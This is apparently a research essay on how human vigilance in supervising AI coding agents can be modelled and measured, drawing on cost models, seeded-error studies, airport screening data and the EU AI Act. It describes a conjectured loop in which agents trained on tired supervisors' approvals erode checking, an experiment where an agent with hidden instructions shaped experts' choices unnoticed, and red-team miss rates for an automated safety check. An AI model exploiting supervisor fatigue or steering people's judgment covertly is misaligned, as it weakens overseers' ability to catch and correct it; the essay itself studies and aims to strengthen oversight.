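| People check an agent's work less as they get used to it | Observed for approval prompts and code review, with the cause uncertain |
| People rate agreeable output more highly | Observed in chat |
| Training on an imperfect reward makes wrong output more convincing | Observed in question answering and programming |
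| Approvals from tired supervisors become a training reward for agents | Conjecture |
| Agents trained on those approvals make supervisors check less | Conjecture |

The step from tired approval to training is the most uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues say that companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and user disapproval, among other signals, but companies don't have to use these evaluations as training rewards. Clicking "approve" mid-task is also different from rating an answer for a developer. A company could leave approvals out of training, or use only those a second person has checked.

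User ratings may not discourage agents from making supervision harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less skeptical, and they cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This argument is good for warnings and delays, which take time immediately while the errors they prevent may never be visible. It is weaker for errors that users discover themselves, since users are unlikely to give a high rating to an agent that deletes their database.

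An experiment could test the missing steps. Developers could train two copies of an agent on the same kinds of task, one using approvals from the start of people's sessions and the other using approvals from the end. They would then randomly assign new supervisors to work with one copy or the other. If supervisors caught fewer of the same planted errors with the copy trained on late approvals, that would be evidence for the loop. If the catch rates were similar, training on tired people's approvals would probably matter less than Mitchell and colleagues fear, at least over a single round of training.

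## When checking less is the right response

A supervisor who checks a better agent less often may be making a sensible decision, because checking takes time and most of the work a supervisor reads is correct. If every fall in vigilance counted against an agent, a developer who halved the agent's error rate could lose points because supervisors responded as they should.

Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that finding it avoids, and k the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

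p · d · L > k

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a check catches half of all errors, and each check costs $6 (six minutes of someone paid $60 an hour). If the agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a check saves $10 on average, which is more than it costs. The expected cost per output is then $16, with $6 for the check and $10 for the errors it misses. If a new version gets only 1% wrong, a check saves $5, which is less than it costs, so the supervisor stops checking. The expected cost per output falls to $10, all of it from errors.

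The catch rate has dropped from 50% to zero, the worst possible vigilance score. Yet nobody is worse off, because escaped errors still cost $10 per output and the supervisor has six more minutes for other work. If the supervisor had kept checking the new version, the total cost of escaped errors and checking time would have been $11 per output.

Warranted checking is the amount justified by the agent's true error rate, the stakes, and the time and resources that checking takes. If this is the right standard, an evaluator should object only when supervisors check less or more than is warranted.

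The stakes vary between outputs. At a 1% error rate, a check is worth its cost when an error would cost more than $1,200, so the same supervisor can reasonably skip checking a prototype and still read a command that could delete a live database. Similarly, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's automated check for most work but tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

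False alarms make checking more expensive than the basic rule implies. If the supervisor wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and redoing each one costs $40, false alarms add about $2 to each check, bringing its cost to about $8. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile then rises from 1.2% to 1.6%.

Checking can also stop being worthwhile because the supervisor is bad at it. If a check finds only a quarter of errors, it saves just $5 at an error rate of 2%, even if the agent hasn't improved. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI answered 68.9% of questions correctly. People working without help were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which is less than a third of the AI's errors. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on their confidence improved accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points. The participants were members of the public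 answering difficult test questions, and engineers who know their own code would probably find more errors. But where people seldom find errors, a better check, such as an automatic test, would help more than asking them to read more carefully.

### Complacency compared with what?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related argument about older automation in 2000. A missed fault does not prove complacency, because someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once. Even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that the term "complacency" serves to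 "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault.

A serious objection to Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment is that people who caught only a third of the failures may have been giving steering and fuel management the attention those tasks deserved.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and measures how efficiently people actually monitored. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse, so complacency does not seem to explain their poor monitoring.

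The calculated optimum is also open to dispute. In this model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but under the rule above, a lower error rate justifies less checking. An evaluator who scores supervisors against an optimum would have to defend the costs and assumptions behind it.

It is easier to define a complete check. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants managed a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. They could usually verify a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each hidden until clicked. The paper also reviews earlier studies in which 21% to 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without verifying it properly. Few people who had opened every necessary reading made this mistake.

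A complete check may be more than the situation warrants. If an aid almost never fails, someone who opens two of its three readings has not fully verified the diagnosis, but the third may not have been worth the time.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice have a similar concept, appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring it in two parts. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measure excludes cases where the first answer matches the advice, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, and this leaves four kinds of case.

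| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

One measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. The other is how often they keep their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who switches in 16 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 80% and 40%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%, so people cannot do well on both measures by accepting every answer.

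Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice shows whether someone who accepts good advice changed their mind or already agreed. It also distinguishes someone whom the AI talked out of a correct diagnosis from someone who would have got it wrong anyway.

An agent's supervisor usually has no answer of their own before seeing the agent's. Developers, for example, do not write a feature themselves before asking an agent to write it. The only remaining cases are those in which the supervisor approves or rejects work that is right or wrong, and the catch rate and false-alarm rate already cover these. But these rates do not show whether the supervisor could have found the missed errors.

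An evaluator could estimate how much extra vigilance would help by giving the same work to similar people and telling them to look for errors. If these people catch 80% of the errors and the agent's usual supervisors catch 30%, the supervisors are missing many errors that they could find. If these people catch only 35%, the errors are hard to see, and extra vigilance would achieve little.

Appropriate reliance also depends on how a decision turned out, while warranted checking depends on the odds when the supervisor made it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, someone who always makes the best choice still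 accepts an average of 0.15 errors per answer. Biswas therefore mainly measures regret, the expected loss compared with the best available choice, which is zero for this person.

### Trust and checking can move separately

A fall in checking does not prove that trust has risen. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students. Of these, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it, and 37% said they generally trusted the chatbot's answers. People who trusted the chatbot more did not report checking it noticeably less (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

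The survey used one question to measure trust and one to measure checking, and people may not report their own checking accurately. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12 and was still not significant. Yazan and colleagues used browsing records, which are better evidence about behavior, and did link trust to less checking.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not determine how much a supervisor should check, because trust is mainly a belief about p, and p is only one part of the rule.

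### When the supervisor misjudges the agent

The case for checking less depends on the supervisor knowing how often the agent is wrong, which is hard to learn from experience when errors are rare. Someone who checks 100 outputs and notices half the errors has a 37% chance of finding none if the agent's error rate is 2%, and a 61% chance if it is 1%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the agent is good enough to leave unchecked.

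Supervisors who stop checking also lose their main source of information about the AI. In Biswas's simulation, people learn the AI's true quality only by checking, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly favorable impression. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

This makes an occasional check worth more than the errors it catches. In the example with a 1% error rate, checking one output in ten costs $0.60 per output and saves $0.50, so the information costs $0.10. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the supervisor would find an error about once in 400 outputs instead of once in 2,000. That is slow, but without any checks the supervisor might never notice the change. A large drop in checking is therefore easier to justify than a complete stop.

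Seeing an agent fail can help a supervisor correct their estimate of its reliability more quickly. Manzey and colleagues found that failures of an automated aid affected people's behavior more than good experience with it did. But one memorable failure could lead a supervisor to check more than the agent's error rate justifies.

People may also copy one another. Biswas simulated workers who could see colleagues accepting AI answers unchecked and who found this behavior more attractive the more common it was. This raised the measure of accepted errors from about 0.30 to 0.51, even though the AI was no worse. Making colleagues' checking visible reversed the effect. Biswas assumed the strength of this social influence, so the simulation shows how a whole team could stop checking but not how often this happens.

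Rare, expensive errors are the hardest to allow for. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a $100,000 error, in addition to the $1,000 errors in 1% of outputs. If a check is as likely to find the rare error as the others, the rare error adds $5 to the value of each check, bringing it to $10, which is more than the check costs. But a supervisor has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 outputs without encountering the rare error, so most supervisors who judged by experience would stop checking when they should continue.

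### When someone else bears the loss

In the first example, the improvement from 2% to 1% harmed nobody, but the result differs with other figures. When the error rate falls below 1.2%, checking is no longer worthwhile and escaped errors jump.

| Agent's error rate | Does checking pay? | Cost of checking | Cost of escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | $6 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| 1.3% | Yes | $6 | $6.50 | $12.50 |
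| 1.1% | No | $0 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| 1% | No | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The total cost falls with every improvement in the agent, but when its error rate drops from 1.3% to 1.1%, the cost of escaped errors rises from $6.50 to $11. If a company pays for the checks and its customers suffer from the errors, the customers are worse off with the better agent, even though the supervisor followed the rule exactly. The company saves $6 on checks and could compensate them for the extra $4.50, but it may not.

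Supervisors can also stop checking sooner than is best for everyone. If a supervisor pays the full cost of checking but bears only half the loss from errors, a check at an error rate of 2% is worth $5 to them, which is less than it costs. They stop checking, and the total cost of checking and errors rises from $16 to $20.

Qi and Wang describe a conflict over a different cost, that of the AI itself. When a firm pays for the AI on every project, workers who judge the AI correctly may still spend less time on each project, and start more projects, than would be most profitable for the firm. Charging workers part of the AI's cost encourages them to put more effort into each project. In the model, charging them the full cost can be best when the AI is cheap, but as the AI gets more expensive, the firm should pay a larger share so that workers keep using it.

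### Paying people to keep checking

An employer who still wants careful checking could try paying for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that in the earlier example the employer can see whether an output is right but not whether the worker checked it, and pays a bonus for every correct output. Checking raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by only p × d, so the bonus must be at least k / (p × d) to make a check worthwhile.

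| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Average payment per output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $600 | $594 |
| 1% | $1,200 | $1,194 |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $11,994 |

The employer pays these sums to obtain a check that costs the worker $6. Almost all the money is wasted, because the worker would usually have earned the bonus without checking.

The figures are so extreme partly because pay cannot go below zero. An employer who could fine workers for errors would not need such large bonuses, but few people would accept a job with a possible $12,000 fine. Workers may also check because of professional pride or fear of dismissal, which this calculation leaves out. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This claim about people's motives is plausible, but an economic model cannot establish it.

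Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and workers are indifferent to risk, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated payment rules that depend only on accuracy, the proven minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p increases a hundredfold, while its logarithm only doubles. A more complicated rule might therefore cost much less, but its cost would still rise without limit as p approaches zero.

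As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's outputs and paying workers to correct them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and each correction earns $240, a worker who finds half of them earns an average of $6 per output. This covers the worker's cost of checking no matter how rarely the AI itself is wrong, and the employer pays $6 per output instead of $594 or more. The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

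An employer should not always use this scheme. At an error rate of 1%, it would pay $6 for each check and save only $5 on average. Weak incentives to check are a problem only where a check is still worth its cost, for example because an error could be very expensive.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer might rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an agent's overall error rate is 1%, but all its errors fall in a recognizable tenth of its work, where the rate is 10%. Averaged over all outputs, checking only that tenth costs $0.60 per output and leaves $5 in losses from missed errors. The total is $5.60, compared with $10 for an agent whose errors could be anywhere.

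This supervisor leaves 90% of outputs unread but still catches half of all errors. An evaluator who looked only at the number of checks would penalize the agent for making supervision easier.

### Letting software approve instead

A supervisor also has reason to check less when software can check more cheaply. If an automated check removes 80% of the errors from an agent with a 2% error rate, only 0.4% of outputs still contain an error, and a human check is then worth $2. The human check may be worth even less if people tend to miss the same errors as the software, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did.

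Anthropic also compared its automated check with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

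These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automated ones, reversing the comparison. Users also chose how to approve actions, so the two groups may have been doing different work. On the other hand, the automated check lets Claude work longer without interruption, which may have given it more chances to do harm.

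The comparison is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the tester experiment supports the same conclusion and does not depend on which sessions Anthropic flagged. Together they make it likely that the automated check is better than a typical user at stopping plainly dangerous commands. It is less clear how well the check handles difficult ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the check missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. An independent test on ambiguous cases found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

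The automated check also covers only part of a supervisor's job. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, so it would not catch an agent averaging the wrong column in a spreadsheet. Users who stop approving individual commands may be right to do so, but they have as much reason as before to review the finished work. Some may also move their effort elsewhere, as experienced Claude Code users seem to do by interrupting the agent more often.

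Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user, who may not have watched the agent for hours, then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the check flagged as risky. An evaluator should test whether users can still make a good decision when manual approval resumes, and should not penalize an agent because its users approve fewer commands by hand.

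### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

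Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company can therefore reduce routine checking or automate some of it. But showing that supervision costs more than it saves would not justify a high-risk system that nobody can understand or stop.

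The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't cover most coding agents, because ordinary programming is not a listed use, but it would cover an agent that screens job applicants. An employer saves money by checking that agent's work less, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the loss.

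## How a supervisor's vigilance can be measured

To judge whether a supervisor is checking too little, an evaluator has to estimate how many errors that supervisor would catch. The most direct way is to plant errors and count how many the supervisor finds. Records of ordinary work, such as how long a review took or how often the supervisor refused approval, are easier to collect, and an evaluator can add questionnaires or sensors. These other measures are useful only if they rise and fall with the number of errors people catch, and few studies have checked whether they do.

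### Seeded errors

Planted, or seeded, errors are useful because the evaluator knows what was wrong. An agent's own errors are harder to count, because the ones everybody missed leave no record.

Dissanayake and colleagues used seeded errors to test several other measures at once. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their pulse, while software logged their typing. In each task, the agent wrote a function directly into the file, and the participant had to make it pass automatic checks before submitting it. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

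The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect, and one that visibly failed. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. A visible failure did not pass the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers varied the order between participants, and after the first round they showed each participant how their three solutions had done.

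Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did about a silent defect | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
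| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect (by any route) | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Recording only whether people checked would have shown no change between the rounds, although the share of defects they fixed nearly doubled. People got better at choosing checks and reading the results. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

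Counting only fixes also understates vigilance. In four tasks the participant recognized the defect but lacked the skill to repair it. A supervisor who can refuse an agent's work or send it back doesn't need to be able to repair it, so an evaluator should count objections as catches too.

The results depend heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. If an evaluator planted errors like those in the billing task with one agent and errors like those in the other task with a second agent, the two agents' supervisors would appear to differ enormously even if they were equally vigilant. Programming skill also matters. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Previous experience with AI agents made no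 detectable difference.

### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added the threat. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

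The largest study of how well this works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. One of their questions was how many each screener has to see before the score means much. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long should have reliability

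r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

This formula, known as the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. In the first six months, a screener had to see 93 fictional threats for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. By the last six months, the number had risen to 189. Screeners were by then catching so many of the images that their detection rates differed little. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year.

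If planted coding errors behaved like the airport's images in those first six months, a supervisor's score would have a reliability of about 0.33 with 20 errors and 0.09 with four. These figures would be too low if supervisors of agents differ more than trained screeners do, which they may. Still, a handful of planted errors is probably a poor measure of one person's vigilance. Pooling a few results from each of many supervisors can better measure an agent's effect on vigilance.

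Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners, who found the item 79% of the time. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% rather than 79%. Hit rates on fictional threats therefore help predict whether screeners find real items, but they leave much of the outcome unexplained. An earlier study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

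Screeners also caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners considered about a third of the fictional images at one airport unrealistic. A planted coding error could also be recognizable as fake, for instance if it is written in a style the agent never uses, and the catch rate would then overstate the supervisor's vigilance.

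The airport's system had no usable false-alarm rate. It counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were correct because the bag contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or c, or tell a screener who has become better at seeing threats from one who has only become more suspicious. Some systems avoid this problem by showing pictures of whole bags, including bags known to be harmless. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found reliable scores with whole-bag images of checked baggage but not with threats projected into cabin bags, where high hit rates may again have left little room for differences between screeners. An evaluator of agents could likewise plant outputs known to be correct alongside the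 seeded errors.

Fictional threats can show changes in a person's vigilance as well as differences between people. A newsletter from the Swiss research center CASRA (2018) describes a study that used them at airport checkpoints and found that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

### When the test raises alertness

Airports use fictional threats to keep screeners vigilant as well as to measure their vigilance, because real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people miss more of what they seldom see. This is good for security but makes measurement harder, because the fictional threats change the vigilance they are meant to measure.

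Suppose an agent gets one output in a hundred wrong, and an evaluator plants errors in another nine. If error frequency affected supervisors as target frequency affected participants in Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiment, supervisors would catch 84% of errors during the evaluation but only 70% once it ended. The evaluation would also make an agent that induces complacency look better than it is, because the planted errors would remind supervisors to stay alert when the agent's own record would not.

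The same effect probably occurred in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Four of its six tasks had a defect, and between the rounds participants learned which of their solutions had failed. One participant who had felt sure of all three solutions said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The improvement from 27.8% to 51.4% may therefore be due as much to suspicion as to practice. The first-round figure better indicates how people treat an agent they have no particular reason to doubt, although the stakes were low and one participant said they would have checked serious work more.

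A visible failure may also raise alertness, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. An evaluator who planted every error just after an obvious mistake could get a much higher catch rate than one who waited.

This result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the figure to 27%. The difference was barely significant (p = .046) and was one of many the researchers examined. Overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects, whether the visible failure in that round came before or after the defect. That comparison is also confounded, because everyone had seen a visible failure in the first round before they started the second.

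Immediate feedback causes another problem at airports. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it has not added one. Similarly, a supervisor who reports a suspicious command and learns that the evaluator did not plant it may take this as permission to run the command.

### Review time and pauses

Review time is easy to record, and it was the best passive signal in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The association remained after controlling for round and the task's position in the session.

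Some of those extra minutes may result from catching the defect, since a participant who finds it must then fix it and test the repair. Typing records show that participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 minutes of typing when they fixed it, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 minutes when they missed it. So participants did not spend most of the extra time writing a repair by hand. They may have spent it reading and thinking, but they may also have spent part of it waiting while the agent made the repair. Measuring the time up to a participant's first objection would separate the reading and thinking from the wait for a repair.

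Other signs of activity, including typing speed, deletions and mouse movement, did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, so an evaluator who treats a busy log as a sign of vigilance could be badly misled. Inactivity is also hard to interpret. A long pause in a laboratory probably means that the supervisor is reading, but a supervisor working at home could be at lunch. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Similarly, a long delay before a code review may mean only that the request was waiting in a queue.

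### Approvals, questions and copied text

When an agent needs permission to act, the approval rate and its opposite, the override rate, can be calculated without collecting extra data. But both depend on the agent's accuracy as well as on the supervisor, so the rising approvals in Yu and colleagues' code-review data have at least two explanations. Planting errors can help to separate them. If approvals rise while the supervisor catches the same share of comparable planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If approvals rise and that share falls, the supervisor is letting more errors through. Comments are no easier to interpret, since the reviewers wrote fewer of them as they approved more, but the wording hardly changed.

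Requests for evidence seem closer to vigilance, because the supervisor has to notice that something is missing. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise, reasoning that one who stops asking has probably stopped reviewing. That inference is shaky, because a supervisor can read the code carefully without asking for anything. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28 silent defects and found two of them without a targeted test. Many questions also produce no useful evidence. In 23 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. An evaluator should therefore have someone read each question and record what it could have revealed.

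Liu and colleagues tried to detect overreliance automatically from the logs of 77 chatbot users. They split the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches by computer, and kept the groups that predicted how much planted misinformation ended up in people's answers. When planning a trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People who relied less on the chatbot also tended to read the task carefully before consulting it.

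None of the five patterns that Liu and colleagues describe appeared in all three of their tasks. Heavy copying was a warning sign in trip planning, but not when people ranked survival equipment, where there was little to copy. A rule learned from one kind of work may therefore fail on another. Copying is also a poor measure when a coding agent edits files itself. The method may still be useful for one stable job if an evaluator first tests the patterns against seeded errors in that job.

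### Eyes and pulse

Sensors could provide a measure of vigilance that supervisors can't easily fake, but neither the glasses nor the watch in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment measured it reliably.

The gaze data show how such a measure can go wrong. Across all participants, tasks where the participant fixed the defect had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute than tasks where the participant missed it (147 against 167), as if careful people looked longer at each spot. But 16 participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. For a typical one of them, a threshold based on the group average would have rated the successful task as the less vigilant one. After the researchers adjusted for time on the task and other factors, the link within individuals was too uncertain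 to establish.

The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to analyze. Heart and breathing measures from the watch did not reliably differ between correct and defective code, or between caught and missed defects. Participants' physical arousal did decline over the session, probably because they got used to the laboratory. They became better at catching defects during those same tasks, so an evaluator who treated falling arousal as a sign of falling vigilance would have been wrong. Averaging over a whole task could hide a brief reaction to a suspicious line of code, and better sensors might detect one. For now, there is little reason to monitor supervisors with sensors like these.

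### What supervisors say about themselves

Confidence was a nearly useless measure of vigilance. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had missed the silent defect. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed it. Learning their first-round results did not make their second-round confidence noticeably more accurate.

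Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better, as long as the researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's other ratings. Participants rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent longer or run the code more often than usual. The 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. Comparing different people did not work, because someone who habitually gives a 5 may check no more than someone who habitually gives a 3. The timing of the ratings is a reason to discount part of this result, since participants gave them after the task, when those who had found a defect knew that their checking had worked.

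People seem to vary in whether they can report their own lapses. Some of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment knew that they were not checking, and one called it a "discipline problem". Another said that when very busy they might not realize they were not checking. A questionnaire would therefore record only the lapses that people notice.

Experts can also misjudge an agent's influence on them. Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the calculations and gives advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The paper behind the post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Each specialist analyzed data with Claude Code and recommended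 whether to expand or end a fictional program that advised farms. The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, as would happen if they followed the agent in 72% of the choices and ignored it in the rest, agreeing by chance half the time. A coin flip also set which final recommendation the agent favored, but the effect was only 17 percentage points and not statistically significant. By then, though, the agent had already shaped the analysis. Its four randomly assigned preferences about method were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

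When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An evaluator who relied on these accounts would greatly underestimate the agent's influence.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was never wrong, and the result doesn't show that the experts failed to catch errors. They may also have been aware of the agent's influence without mentioning it, since people asked to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it and not who suggested it. The German news site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the main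 result, because the 86% is so far from the 50% expected by chance, but the prediction of final recommendations was exploratory and deserves more caution.

Many of the decisions that agents influence have no correct answer, so an evaluator cannot plant an error in them. The evaluator can instead use a coin flip to choose which option the agent favors, then measure how far the supervisor goes along with it, without relying on anyone's memory. A high figure may mean that good arguments persuaded the supervisor or that the supervisor never considered the alternative, and the evaluator would need other evidence to tell which.

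### Signals of weakening oversight

Mitchell and colleagues propose six ways to detect that a supervisor's oversight is weakening. They draw most of them from earlier research, such as work on doctors who see too many automatic alerts, and present two as new. The table compares their proposals with the evidence, which comes from supervision of AI agents unless otherwise noted.

| What to monitor | Warning sign | Evidence so far |
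|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, or don't get longer as the work becomes more complex | Longer tasks went with more catches in one experiment; a fall over time is apparently untested as a warning |
| Overrides | The supervisor disagrees less over time or as the work becomes more complex | Observed in code review, where better code is another explanation |
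| Requests for evidence (new) | The supervisor doesn't ask for more when stakes rise | Apparently untested in this form |
| Canaries, their name for seeded errors | The supervisor misses a planted error | Tested in coding studies, and at length in airports |
| The agent's style and the supervisor's fatigue (new) | The agent's output changes as the supervisor tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim | Apparently untested |
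| Audits of past decisions | A later review finds approvals that should not have happened | Apparently untested as a measure of vigilance |

Of these measures, only seeded errors record a missed error as it happens. The others may still help in deciding when to plant one. For instance, if a supervisor's reviews suddenly become much shorter, a seeded error could show whether they have stopped reading or have learned where to look.

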